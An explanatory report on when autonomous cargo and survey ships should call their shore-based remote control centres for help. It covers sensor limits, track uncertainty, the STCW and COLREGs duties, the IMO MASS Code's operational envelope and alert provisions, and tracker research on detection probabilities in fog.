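# When an autonomous ship should call its remote control centre for help

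## What does a remote control centre do for an autonomous ship?

A remote control centre is a place ashore from which people monitor autonomous ships, advise them and, if necessary, steer them. An autonomous ship can carry out some functions (in this report, navigation) for some time without a person controlling it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls such a ship a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship, or MASS. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) writes that the industry's attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them.

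The Japanese cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 has an autonomous navigation system and runs between Kushiro and Hitachi, a route with crowds of fishing boats and sometimes thick fog, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). A similar ship with nobody on the bridge might be making 12 knots there in fog when its radar picks up a faint, intermittent echo three nautical miles ahead. The cameras show only fog, and no vessel in that direction is broadcasting its position. The echo could come from a small fishing boat or from breaking waves. The ship would reach a stationary boat in 15 minutes, or one approaching head-on at the same speed in seven and a half.

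The software can act alone, either holding its course and risking a collision or turning away from something that may not exist, perhaps into the path of a boat that no sensor has detected. Or it can send a support call, which is any request for an operator's attention, from a question or a request for approval to a full transfer of control. The operator may recognise what the software cannot classify, but needs time to understand the situation, has the same poor radar picture, and has less attention for other ships in the meantime. Every rule about when a ship should call therefore has to balance the risk of leaving the software to act on bad data against the risk of calling so often that operators have too little attention left to help.

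### From sensor to rudder

Navigation software repeats five steps throughout a voyage: it collects sensor data, combines the data into a picture of nearby objects, predicts where those objects will go, plans a course, and steers.

An autonomous ship relies mainly on radar to detect objects at long range. Radar sends out radio pulses and uses the timing and direction of the echoes to locate objects miles away, even in darkness or fog, but it gives little idea of what they are. Waves and rain also return echoes, and the filters that remove wave echoes can remove the weak echo from a small wooden or fibreglass boat.

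Cameras are better for telling a buoy from a trawler. They measure direction precisely but distance poorly, and fog blocks their view. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, maps nearby shapes precisely, so it is most useful close to a quay. Its range is short, and fog scatters the light.

Satellite positioning gives only the ship's own position. The software uses that position to place everything else on the chart, so a false one shifts other vessels relative to the charted rocks and channel. Other ships' positions also arrive through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio broadcast of each vessel's identity, position, course and speed. AIS works in fog and around headlands, but it contains only what other vessels transmit, including any errors, and many small craft carry no transmitter. In the fog case, the lack of an AIS signal is therefore weak evidence that no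 vessel is there.

The ships now in service combine these sources. *Autonomous Seas* (The Nippon Foundation, 2026) reports that Genbu, a Japanese container ship built for autonomous operation, uses cameras and radar together. *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (NYK, 2026) describes the system that the shipping company NYK chose for a car carrier. The system applies image recognition to camera pictures and automatically analyses radar targets, then displays collision risks, draws up an avoidance plan and carries it out. The crew supervises and can switch to manual steering at once.

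Fusion means deciding which measurements belong to the same object and merging them into a track, which is a running estimate of that object's position, course and speed, with its uncertainty. A common rule is to accept a new track only after several detections within a set number of antenna turns, such as three in five. The faint echo is right at such a threshold, so a single detection can determine whether the planner treats it as an object to avoid or the rest of the chain never receives it.

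Prediction starts from the object's track, which gives its position **p** and velocity **v** relative to the ship. If both hold course and speed, they are closest at time t = −(**p**·**v**)/|**v**|², when the distance between them is |**p** + **v**t|. The calculation is easy, but its inputs can be inaccurate. Suppose the radar fixes the object twice, one minute apart, with an error of about 50 metres each time in a given direction. The speed calculated from those fixes is uncertain by about 1.2 metres per second (√2 × 50 ÷ 60). Ten minutes ahead, the predicted position is uncertain by about 700 metres, so a pass that looks safe could be a collision. More detections reduce the error, but the radar detects an object with a faint echo less often.

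The planner then looks for a course and speed that keep clear of the tracks and the shallows and comply with the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When ships are in sight of one another, these rules mostly determine which one gives way. When fog prevents ships from seeing each other, neither has the right of way. Each must proceed at a safe speed, and one that detects another by radar alone must judge whether the two are getting too close and, if so, act in ample time. The rules also require a lookout by sight and hearing, and they forbid assumptions based on scanty information, especially from radar. The drafters had experienced officers in mind, so a programmer has to turn "ample time" and "scanty" into numbers.

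Steering, the last step, turns the plan into rudder and engine commands. It is the most reliable step, but it does not protect against earlier mistakes, since an autopilot will follow a course based on a false track as precisely as any other.

This chain should produce what mariners call situation awareness: knowing what is around the ship, what it means and what will happen next. The operator ashore needs it too, and has to build it from screens. A project page by the European Space Agency (ESA) lists what must reach the shore for a remotely steered vessel: camera streams, the sound of the engine, the vessel's position, heading and speed, and the AIS data of the ships around it. None of that would improve visibility in the fog. The operator adds experience and can talk to other people who may know what is out there, such as the local vessel traffic service or the crews of nearby ships.

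### Watching, advising and steering

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes four modes of work from ISO/TS 23860, an international vocabulary for autonomous ships. In monitoring, the operator watches the ship, its automation and its surroundings on displays, and alarms draw attention to anything unusual. Strategic control means giving instructions to a whole fleet, such as a policy for saving fuel. Tactical control concerns a single ship over a short period. The operator changes the route or speed, and the automation carries out the change. In direct control, the operator overrides the automation and works the ship's functions from ashore.

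In the fog case, an operator who is monitoring the ship might notice the flickering echo before the ship calls. The operator could respond tactically, by ordering six knots and a wider berth, or take direct control of the rudder. Direct control requires a takeover, in which the operator comes to understand the situation and assumes control. In Neurohr and colleagues' example of port entry, the automation brings the ship to a harbour whose shape makes berthing difficult, so the operator either adjusts what the automation is doing or controls individual functions remotely.

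The layout of a centre follows from these modes. At the Japanese centre in Nishinomiya, operators in one booth monitor many ships, while a navigation officer in a second and an engineer in a third each support an individual ship, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Completion of World’s First ‘Fleet Operation Center’ for Remote Navigation Support* (2024). Massterly, a joint venture of the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, runs a centre at Horten in Norway that makes a similar division with screens. When Kongsberg Maritime announced tests there in 2024, the design kept a combined view of three ships visible at all times, with a "high attention mode" for whichever ship needed help. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describes a scheme in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* in which another shore crew takes responsibility for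 some of the ships if several have trouble at once.

In *Greener, smarter and safer shipping through autonomy*, Holm, Massterly's chief operating officer, presents a plan in which software would replace the lookout and the helmsman, an operator ashore would be the officer of the watch, and a supervisor would have the master's final responsibility. A human lookout reports every sighting and lets the officer decide which ones matter. Software that reported everything would keep an operator busy with one ship, so somebody has to decide in advance what it may leave out.

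### Ships that a person steers throughout

The question of when to call the centre arises only if software steers the ship and a person steps in when the software needs help. On many of the vessels that remote control centres now serve, a person ashore steers the whole time.

Inland shipping has the most remote control centres. *Beyond Technology* (Kia, 2026) reports that Seafar, an Antwerp company, has equipped more than 55 vessels and logged over 25,000 operating hours. Its operators sit at a desk with live camera pictures, charts, radar and joysticks. According to Splash247's *Seafar starts up Germany’s first remote-controlled inland waterway shipping centre*, Seafar's Duisburg centre opened in 2024 with three desks for skippers and one for a traffic controller, who also watched the vessels' movements. Seafar's *Operating vessels from shore control center* lists full automation, with one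 operator for several vessels, as the last step of an upgrade path. Seafar therefore offers this to customers, but the document is no evidence that it is daily practice.

Another inland operator, Dari, keeps a watchkeeper on the bridge as the "eyes" of the person steering from shore while the captain sleeps. Raymon Berkhout of Dari explains in Rotterdam Maritime Capital's *Remote sailing with less crew* that three operators working in shifts can keep a vessel moving around the clock. Because each vessel needs three operators a day, Dari gains more from rest and continuous sailing than from a smaller headcount.

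The best-known example at sea is Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre Norwegian vessel that surveys the seabed and inspects offshore installations with nobody aboard. In October 2025 the Norwegian authorities allowed it to work entirely by remote operation without a support vessel nearby, according to Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025). Massterly is responsible for the remote navigation, according to Riviera's *USVs shape the future of subsea surveys*. Yet the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) calls the same vessel "fully autonomous", so the label does not reliably show who is steering. A vessel under remote control also depends heavily on its data link, and Kongsberg Maritime reports that the link to Reach Remote 1 occasionally failed because seagulls had nested on the satellite antennas.

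Some companies keep a constant watch as a matter of policy. OMS Group, which surveys routes for undersea cables, opened a centre in Singapore in September 2026 and employs certified master mariners there as pilots. They continuously watch the uncrewed vessels instead of leaving them to unsupervised automation, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026).

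### Ships that sail themselves and call for help

Japan has made the most progress with larger autonomous ships. Under MEGURI2040, a programme funded by The Nippon Foundation, a passenger ferry, two container ships and Hokuren Maru No. 2 passed government inspection as autonomous ships between December 2025 and March 2026. The Nippon Foundation (2026) reported in August that all four were in commercial service, with support from the Nishinomiya centre and a second, mobile centre in a cargo trailer.

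These ships sail themselves only part of the time. Slides by the DFFAS+ Consortium (2022), which developed part of the technology, show the level of automation changing during a voyage with the sea area and conditions, and people keeping lookout or steering where necessary. Satoru Kuwahara, the programme's project director, told NYK that the system allows for human intervention when traffic is dense or the system becomes less stable. The bridge is meant to be empty, but the ship still has people aboard. A Japanese ship can therefore get help from its own crew as well as from the shore, so a count of calls to the centre would understate how often the ship needs human help.

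In a 2022 trial over a 790-kilometre round trip, the autonomous system was in use for 97.4 per cent of the outward journey and 99.7 per cent of the return. These figures are encouraging, but they measure only time or distance under automation, and one bad minute in the remainder could matter more than all the rest. One centre supported one ship in that trial. The Foundation planned in 2024 to support four at once. The Nippon.com article *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* reports that at a public demonstration on 27 March 2026 the Nishinomiya centre supported two ships, Genbu in Tokyo and the ferry in the Seto Inland Sea. The centre has more than one booth, so this doesn't mean that each operator supported two ships.

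In July 2025, the Norwegian company Massterly received approval to operate one ship from shore. It went to two ships per operator in October and began a trial with three in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The ships are the electric container ship Yara Birkeland and two cargo vessels, Marit and Therese, that belong to the grocery group ASKO. The operator ashore does the chief engineer's job of looking after electrical power, ballast water and deck machinery. Bridge teams stayed aboard all three ships during the trial, so it does not yet show how many ships one person can navigate from shore. The Horten centre can take over the steering if it has to, according to Kongsberg's *The first electric autonomous ship ever*. SINTEF gives moving the navigator ashore as the next goal, and the captain after that.

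Ocean Infinity comes closer to having uncrewed vessels that call for human help when necessary. In its coastal surveillance work in the Middle East, operators at one centre monitor several uncrewed vessels at once and intervene when required, according to *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026). Haagensen, a company executive, says a small team oversees multiple vessels but gives no ratio. The company also plans to test remote and autonomous operations in Singapore's port waters (CNA, *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations*, August 2026).

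The uncrewed survey industry is only beginning to move from one operator per vessel to several vessels per operator, according to Gilissen (2026) in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*. The clearest ratio for navigation is a planned one, from a feasibility study for automated ferries that ESA summarised in July 2026. The study assumes one operator for every three vessels. The companies behind it have completed a demonstration with several ferries, but the ratio comes from their business case.

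## When is the ship required to call for help?

On a ship with a crew, the officer on watch must notify the master immediately in situations listed in the STCW convention, the international treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. These include poor visibility, present or expected; worrying movements by other ships; difficulty in keeping course; land or a navigation mark that does not appear when expected, or appears unexpectedly; a breakdown of the engines, the steering gear or essential navigation equipment; a radio fault; heavy weather that might damage the ship; and a hazard such as ice or a derelict. The officer must also notify the master in any other emergency and "if in any doubt".

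Most of these entries require the officer to call whether or not they are in doubt. In the fog case, a human officer would have called the master when the fog came down, before the radar picked up any echo. Under the same rules, the officer must still act at once if the ship's safety requires it, and so may already be slowing down or turning while the master is on the way to the bridge.

### Three supervisors instead of one officer

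Dittmann and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Surface Vessel with Remote Human on the Loop*, turned the STCW rules into a software design with three supervisors: one for navigation, one for machinery, and one for coordination. The split resembles the one on a crewed ship, where a deck officer and an engineer keep separate watches.

A vessel that fails to give way shows how a call might pass through such a system. Suppose the autonomous ship is making 12 knots in clear weather when a coaster, also at 12 knots, approaches at right angles from the port side. When they are three nautical miles apart, they are about ten and a half minutes from collision. Under the COLREGs, the coaster must give way, and the autonomous ship must at first hold its course and speed. The navigation supervisor therefore predicts that the coaster will turn or slow down. At two miles, with seven minutes left, the coaster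 has done neither.

The navigation supervisor reports the conflict to the coordinating supervisor. The machinery supervisor reports that the engine and rudder are working normally, so the ship can still get out of the way by itself. The coordinating supervisor sends a support call that gives the conflict, the time left and the ship's intended turn. Meanwhile, the COLREGs require the ship to sound at least five short blasts if it doubts that the coaster is doing enough to avoid a collision. Under the same rules, the ship may turn away once the coaster is clearly not giving way, and must act when the coaster can no longer prevent the collision alone. The operator can try to reach the coaster by radio, but the ship does not have to wait for the result.

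The third supervisor is useful because two minor problems can add up to a serious one. In open water, a weak steering pump might justify only a maintenance note, and a late coaster might be no trouble for a ship that steers well. Together they justify a call that neither of the other supervisors would make.

Some decisions belong to a person, so the ship must call the control centre about them however confident its software is. For example, if the ship receives a distress call from a sinking yacht, it must call the centre even if its machinery is working perfectly and it has an excellent picture of its surroundings. The duty to help people in distress falls on the master, who has to decide whether to divert the ship and what it can usefully do with nobody aboard to pull survivors out of the water.

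### The operational envelope

The coaster case leaves open who chose two miles as the right distance for a call. Designers have to make such decisions before the ship sails, and they record them in the operational envelope. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) bases this envelope on the car industry's operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which an automated system can work. It adds the division of work between people and automation, which the car version leaves out.

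Their envelope has two parts. The first is a set of states, written 𝕆. Each state is one combination of conditions outside the ship, such as wind and traffic density, and inside it, such as the condition of the sensors and engine. The second part takes each function of the ship, such as navigation or cargo handling, and assigns it in every state to automation, to people or to both. For a function *j*, the assignment divides 𝕆 into regions M<sub>j1</sub>, M<sub>j2</sub> and so on, which must meet two conditions:

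M<sub>j1</sub> ∪ M<sub>j2</sub> ∪ … = 𝕆, and M<sub>jk</sub> ∩ M<sub>jl</sub> = ∅ whenever k ≠ l.

The first condition means that the regions cover every state in the envelope, so either the software or the operator is always responsible for navigation there. The second means that no two regions overlap, so the software and the operator can never both have good reason to think that the other is steering. The ship must call for support when it is about to pass from a region where the software navigates to one where the operator does. The only states outside 𝕆 are the fallback states.

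Rødseth and colleagues applied this to a voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway. The round trip has 20 legs and port operations, ten each way, which they reduced to six general situations. One of these is a transit through sheltered water. The software navigates this stretch in normal traffic, but in dense traffic the operator does, under the same arrangement as in port.

The software that makes the switch has four modes. It starts idle, waiting for the operator to hand over control, and then navigates automatically. If the traffic becomes too dense, it sends the operator a request to intervene and enters a transfer mode, in which it keeps steering. If the situation worsens and the response deadline passes before the operator takes control, it switches to a fallback, such as stopping and holding position.

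Traffic density triggers the call because people steer the other ships. A designer can model rocks, weather and visibility, but generally cannot know what a person at another helm will do in a complex situation. The software may predict the most likely manoeuvre, but relying on that prediction can still be too risky. The ship therefore calls even when nothing has gone wrong and no particular track looks doubtful, because its designers have decided in advance that a person should be in charge in dense traffic.

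This makes the rule easy to inspect, but the software still has to determine which state the ship is in. Suppose the envelope allows automatic navigation with up to ten vessels within six nautical miles, and in fog the ship has eight firm tracks and four faint echoes. The software should keep navigating if the echoes are waves, but if they are boats, there are twelve vessels and the operator should already have control. Small boats with no AIS transmitter are the most likely to be missed, and the count matters most in fog. A cautious designer would count every echo that might be a boat and accept more calls. The designer would also want a lower limit for returning control to the software than for calling the operator, say seven vessels instead of ten, so that control does not pass back and forth when the count hovers around ten.

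The envelope is also meant to make approval independent of location. Most of the guidelines reviewed in the paper tied approval to a named area, so a ship that changed routes might need a costly new approval. If the envelope were defined by general conditions, the owner would only have to prove that the new route's conditions fall within those already approved. This works for depth or wave height but is less convincing for traffic, because ten ferries on fixed timetables and ten fishing boats working their nets give the same density but are not equally easy to predict.

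### What the MASS Code requires

In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee, IMO's senior technical body, adopted the first international code for these ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, so that governments can try it out first, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). Its provisions therefore use "should" throughout, and bind a ship only if the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, makes them a condition of approval. The Code covers cargo ships, so it excludes the Japanese passenger ferry. It also covers individual automated functions on ships that still carry a crew.

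Under the Code, each automated system has its own operational design domain and should be able to detect whether it is inside that domain. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope. Like Rødseth and colleagues' version, this envelope includes the allocation of tasks between people and systems. A system can leave its domain while the ship remains in its envelope. For example, if fog obscures the cameras' view but the envelope allows the ship to continue on radar at reduced speed, the ship is in what IMO calls a degraded state. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state. Until it does, it is in an "unsafe state".

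The chapter on alerts comes closest to a list of required calls. Its examples include a ship that enters a fallback state or recognises that it needs to, a ship that has left its envelope and cannot enter a fallback state, and an equipment failure that affects the ship's functions or significantly raises the risk, such as the loss of a backup. Another is a critical system that "exceeds or is about to exceed" its design domain. This last example gives the earliest warning and resembles the STCW duty to call when poor visibility is only expected. If a ship alerted the operator only on entering a fallback state, the alert would come after the ship had already decided to enter it.

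Under a separate provision, the navigation system should keep the ship within predefined limits around its planned route and alert the master if circumstances require a departure from the voyage plan. A small turn around a fishing boat would presumably stay within those limits and need no alert, while a long detour around a fleet would need one. The Code also expects the system to avoid collisions in accordance with the COLREGs, and does not require the operator to approve each manoeuvre.

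The provisions on people are stricter than those on calls for help. The crew or operators responsible for a ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the automation, and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation first. Anyone at a position from which navigation can be controlled should be able to override the automatic system. The override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the automatic system, so that a software crash does not disable both.

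Every ship should have a human master, who is responsible for it at all times, receives its alerts and has the means to intervene. The master may work in the remote control centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. On a cargo ship with a crew, the system would therefore alert a master on board, not ashore. A ship can have several masters during a voyage, but only one at a time. IMO does not limit how many ships one master may have.

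The Code contains almost no numbers. Its template for describing an envelope lists suggested limits on wind, waves, visibility and traffic, such as "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles". Each shipowner has to propose a value for X and persuade the flag state to accept it. A record attached to the ship's safety certificate then lists the limits on automatic operation and the conditions for entering each fallback state. Finding out when a particular ship must call requires reading that record. Two ships on the same route could have different limits and both comply with the Code.

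Leaving the numbers open is reasonable while so few of these ships are in service, but someone has to collect the operating experience on which common limits could be based. According to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, and its agenda includes a working group to plan an "experience-building phase". This phase is meant to gather operational data from ships in service. Records of support calls would be among the most useful data, since they would show how often ships reach the limits of their envelopes and whether the operator then needed to do anything. Ships that follow the Code will have the data for such records, because it calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, kept for at least 30 days. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.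 DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the Norwegian classification society, calls 2032 the earliest date and adds that the mandatory code need not wait for the experience-building phase to finish.

Classification societies had asked for similar documents before the Code existed. Rødseth and colleagues reviewed a 2018 guideline from DNV, then called DNV GL, and a 2020 guideline from the Japanese society ClassNK. ClassNK required a document that set the range of weather, traffic and geography in which the automation could work properly, and others that divided responsibility between people and automation. DNV GL required a description of the same matters, and also proposed that the ship monitor the health of its own systems and raise an alarm in unexpected conditions. This goes further than a list of limits, which cannot include conditions nobody expected. Both guidelines are years older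 than the Code, so they are better evidence of how the approach developed than of what a surveyor would demand today.

### Six kinds of trigger

Taken together, the STCW rules and the Code give six main reasons for a support call.

| Trigger | Examples | Officer's duty under STCW | MASS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor perception | Fog, heavy rain, a dirty lens, an echo that comes and goes | Call in poor visibility, present or expected | Alert when a critical system leaves its design domain or is about to |
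| Ambiguous traffic | Too many vessels, or one that fails to give way | Call when other ships' movements cause concern | Traffic limits in the envelope; alert when the ship must depart from its voyage plan |
| Equipment faults | A dead radar, a failed steering pump | Call when engines, steering or essential equipment break down | Alert when a failure affects the ship's functions or removes a backup |
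| Weather | Wind, waves or rolling beyond a set limit | Call if heavy weather might damage the ship | Weather limits in the envelope; alert when the ship's motions pass a threshold |
| Distress signals | A radio call, a flare, a person in the water | Call in any other emergency | A plan that enables the master to assist; no specific alert |
| Lost position | No satellite signal, or a position that contradicts radar and chart | Call if land, marks or depths are not as expected | No specific alert; falls under the general one for a critical system outside its design domain |

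Some of these triggers are harder to program than others. Sensors measure wind, rolling and most equipment faults directly, so the designer only has to choose a limit. A radio distress call arrives as a coded message that a computer can read, but a flare or a waving arm does not. To recognise ambiguous traffic, the ship must predict what other people will do. Poor perception and lost position are the hardest triggers to program, because the faulty sensor is often the ship's main source of evidence about the fault. A radar that misses a wooden boat shows a clear sea, and a falsified satellite signal can look as valid as a real one.

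A lost data link does not fit the table, because a ship that has lost its link cannot call for support. The centre has to notice the loss instead. IMO recommends that operators be able to see the state of the connection at all times and that the ship enter a fallback state if necessary.

Several triggers often occur together. In a storm, rain clutters the radar, waves hide small craft and a sensor may flood. IMO recommends no more than one alert for each situation where practicable, and as few high-priority alerts as possible. If three supervisors each sent a call about the storm, they would go against this recommendation, which is another reason to have one of them coordinate.

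### Can software follow an "any doubt" rule?

A ship cannot literally follow a rule to call whenever it is in doubt. Every track has some error and every classification is uncertain, so the ship would never stop calling. Even software that tolerated small doubts would soon become a burden. Suppose a ship has 20 tracks, checks each of them once a minute and finds one check in a thousand doubtful. It would make 1,200 checks an hour and call more than once an hour on average.

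Human officers avoid this problem because they do not report every uncertainty. An officer who cannot tell whether a distant light belongs to a trawler or a coaster usually waits, since the light will be clearer in five minutes and nothing depends on it yet. Officers call the master when they are unsure what to do. How unsure they must be depends on their training and experience, and on the master, since some masters tolerate being called at night better than others. STCW can leave this threshold unwritten because its readers already have one.

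Under the COLREGs, by contrast, a ship must assume that a risk of collision exists if there is any doubt. Software can obey this rule without asking anybody. In the fog case, it would treat the faint echo as a boat, slow down and plan a wide turn to starboard. If the water to starboard is clear, the turn is safe whether the echo comes from a boat or from waves. Halving the ship's speed would also give the software twice as long, and so more radar sweeps, to identify the echo.

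The cautious assumption fails when there is a second faint echo to starboard. Avoiding the first possible boat means steering towards the second, so the right course depends on which is real. A workable rule for software would therefore be to call when no available manoeuvre is acceptable under every plausible reading of the situation. This is much narrower than "any doubt" and closer to what a good officer does. Someone must still set the probability below which the software may ignore a reading.

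Such a rule should supplement the fixed triggers. The ship should call as soon as fog arrives, however confident its software is. A crewed ship calls its master in fog for the same reason, so that the master has time to understand the situation before anything happens. One call for the whole fog bank is also less work for the operator than a separate call for every echo in it, provided the operator then keeps watching the ship.

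Neither the fixed triggers nor the narrower rule completely replaces the duty to call when in doubt, which ends the STCW list. An officer can feel that something is wrong without knowing what, and STCW requires that officer to call. The word "doubt" does not occur in the MASS Code. IMO lets flag states treat a remote control centre as an extension of the bridge, so the STCW watchkeeping rules may also apply to its operators, but IMO does not extend them to software. Where those rules apply, an operator who felt uneasy would have to tell the master. A navigation system that has misread a tow as two separate vessels, with high confidence, has no limit to report and no competing interpretation, so it would steer for the gap between them, where the towline is, without calling anyone.

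## How can the ship tell that its picture of the surroundings is unreliable?

Navigation software can judge its own picture only from a list of tracks, numbers that express how uncertain those tracks are, and a few tests for faulty data. With the misread tow, every number could look good. Whether the ship calls when it should therefore depends on what the numbers measure and whether they are accurate.

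### Four kinds of uncertainty

In the fog case, the software can be wrong about four things: the boat's existence, motion, identity and intention. The faint echo may come only from breaking waves. If there is a boat, its estimated position, course and speed may be wrong. It may be an angler's dinghy or a trawler with a long net astern, which needs a much wider berth. The person steering it may be about to turn.

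More radar sweeps usually reduce the first two. Establishing identity usually takes a camera at closer range or a radio call. No sensor measures intention, which becomes apparent only once the other vessel has begun to turn. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) gives the example of a kayak that suddenly enters the path of an autonomous ferry close to the quay. The ferry's lidar might locate the kayak to within a few centimetres and still give no warning of the turn.

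In the tow example, the ship is right about existence and motion and wrong only about identity, which a single "confidence" figure would hide. An image detector's score of 97 per cent usually means that a shape looks very much like a boat. It doesn't indicate where the boat will be in ten minutes.

### What spoils the picture

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, list what interferes with each sensor. Haze, rain, snow, darkness and glare degrade ordinary cameras. Reflections off the water can hide a boat or look like one. Thermal cameras work at night, but heavy rain weakens their picture. *NavEYE* (2026) puts lidar's usual range at 100 to 200 metres, but other ships may be miles away.

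Rain weakens radar signals and adds clutter. Ships use two radar bands, S-band and X-band. S-band has the longer wavelength and works better in bad weather, but it resolves small objects less well. Even X-band can distinguish two objects only if their bearings differ by at least about half a degree to one degree. At three nautical miles, one degree is 97 metres, so two small boats side by side could appear as one.

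Small boats are hard for several types of sensor to detect. They return weak radar echoes and fill only a few pixels of a camera image. Few have to broadcast their position by AIS, since the IMO requires it only on vessels above 300 gross tons and on passenger ships, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026). Adding sensors therefore helps less with a small fishing boat than with a tanker.

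Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the receiver usually loses its position and the fault is obvious. Spoofing is harder to notice because it imitates the signals, and the receiver reports a false position as if nothing were wrong. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, searched the AIS broadcasts of more than 367,000 vessels for movements that no ship could make. It found 31 persistent areas of abnormal GPS activity, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of large-area spoofing, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. RNTF lists the May 2025 grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia off Jeddah among the accidents that people have attributed to spoofing.

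GPS interference also happens outside conflict zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a January 2026 incident involving seven ships approaching Long Beach. The British government now advises the maritime sector to plan for disruption and practise using the alternatives, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

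### Where the object is, and whether it exists

For each track, the software stores a covariance, a table of the estimated size of the errors in position and velocity and how they are linked. The position part can be drawn on a chart as an ellipse around the estimated position. The vessel in *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) updates the covariance with a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining a prediction with a new measurement. With each radar scan, about every 2.5 seconds, the filter predicts where the object should now be and enlarges the ellipse to allow for the elapsed time and possible manoeuvres. The software then looks for a detection inside a "gate", a search area around the predicted position. If it finds one, the filter moves the estimate towards the detection and shrinks the ellipse.

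The software can test whether its ellipses are the right size. For each detection it calculates

d² = **ν**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**ν**,

where **ν** is the gap between the predicted and measured positions and **S** is the covariance that the filter expected for that gap. If the filter's assumptions are right, d² exceeds 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time. If it does so 20 per cent of the time, the ellipse is too small and a planned pass is riskier than it looks. The test has to include detections that fell just outside the gate. Otherwise, the filter throws away the evidence against itself.

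An ellipse describes an object's position on the assumption that the object exists, and a patch of breaking waves can have a neat ellipse too. Many trackers therefore also keep a probability of existence. They update it with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if there is a boat) ÷ P(evidence if there is none).

Suppose a faint return in the fog case has a 0.1 probability of being a boat, given the waters and the season, or odds of 1 to 9. A radar hit is seven times as likely from a boat as from clutter. In clear weather, the camera detects 95 per cent of boats at that range and reports a boat in 1 per cent of images of empty water. In this fog, it detects only 10 per cent of boats.

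| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Before any radar hit | | 0.10 |
| First radar hit | 7 | 0.44 |
| Second radar hit | 7 | 0.84 |
| Then no camera detection, if the software assumes clear weather | 0.05 ÷ 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Then no camera detection, if the software allows for fog | 0.90 ÷ 0.99 | 0.83 |

The last two rows use the same image. Software that assumes clear weather treats the empty image as strong evidence against a boat, although the camera would probably have missed one. A second empty image, counted as independent evidence, would lower the probability of a boat from 0.22 to 0.014. Cameras take several images a second, so the probability could fall close to zero almost at once, even if a boat is there. How high the probability must be before the ship calls depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

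The radar figures also depend on the two hits being independent. Herrmann, García-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System*, note that sea clutter is often correlated in space or time, so a wave that returned one echo may well return another. If the second hit were only twice as likely from a boat as from clutter, the probability of a boat after it would be 0.61, not 0.84. If radar hits a boat on 70 per cent of sweeps and clutter on 10 per cent, each missed sweep also divides the odds of a boat by three, so one miss after the two hits lowers the probability from 0.84 to 0.64.

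Radar software usually discards every return below a threshold, so much of the evidence is lost before this calculation starts. A threshold high enough to keep out clutter also removes small boats. Herrmann and colleagues therefore applied both a high and a low threshold to data from a shore radar overlooking the Trondheim Fjord. A conventional tracker used the returns above the high threshold. A second tracker used those above the low threshold to choose where to search the unfiltered radar data for weak objects that persisted from scan to scan. This could help with the faint echo, but their radar was stationary and used a fixed mask to remove echoes from land. A moving, rolling ship would have to keep recalculating the mask.

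### A real version of the fog mistake

Larsen and Mathiassen (2026), in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, measured what happens when a tracker expects detections that a sensor cannot make. Their uncrewed vessel carried a radar with a range of 1.6 kilometres, which scanned 0.8 times a second, and a lidar with a maximum range of 80 metres, which scanned ten times a second. The tracker therefore received about twelve lidar scans between one radar scan and the next.

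One version of the tracker assumed that the radar and the lidar would each detect any object with probability 0.4, wherever it was. Each lidar scan without a detection therefore multiplied a track's weight by 0.6. After twelve such scans, the track of a vessel 500 metres away, too far for the lidar to detect, would keep about 0.2 per cent of its original weight. In the first of two recordings, adding the working lidar to the radar lowered this tracker's score on a standard measure of tracking accuracy from 85.6 to 10.1 out of 100.

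Larsen and Mathiassen then gave the tracker a detection probability that depended on range and on the radar's blind sector. The lidar's detection probability was 0.95 within 50 metres, 0.2 from 50 to 80 metres, and zero beyond that. The score over both recordings rose from 42.0 to 80.1, and a similar adjustment for clutter raised it to 81.4. Fusion now did better than radar alone, which scored 74.3.

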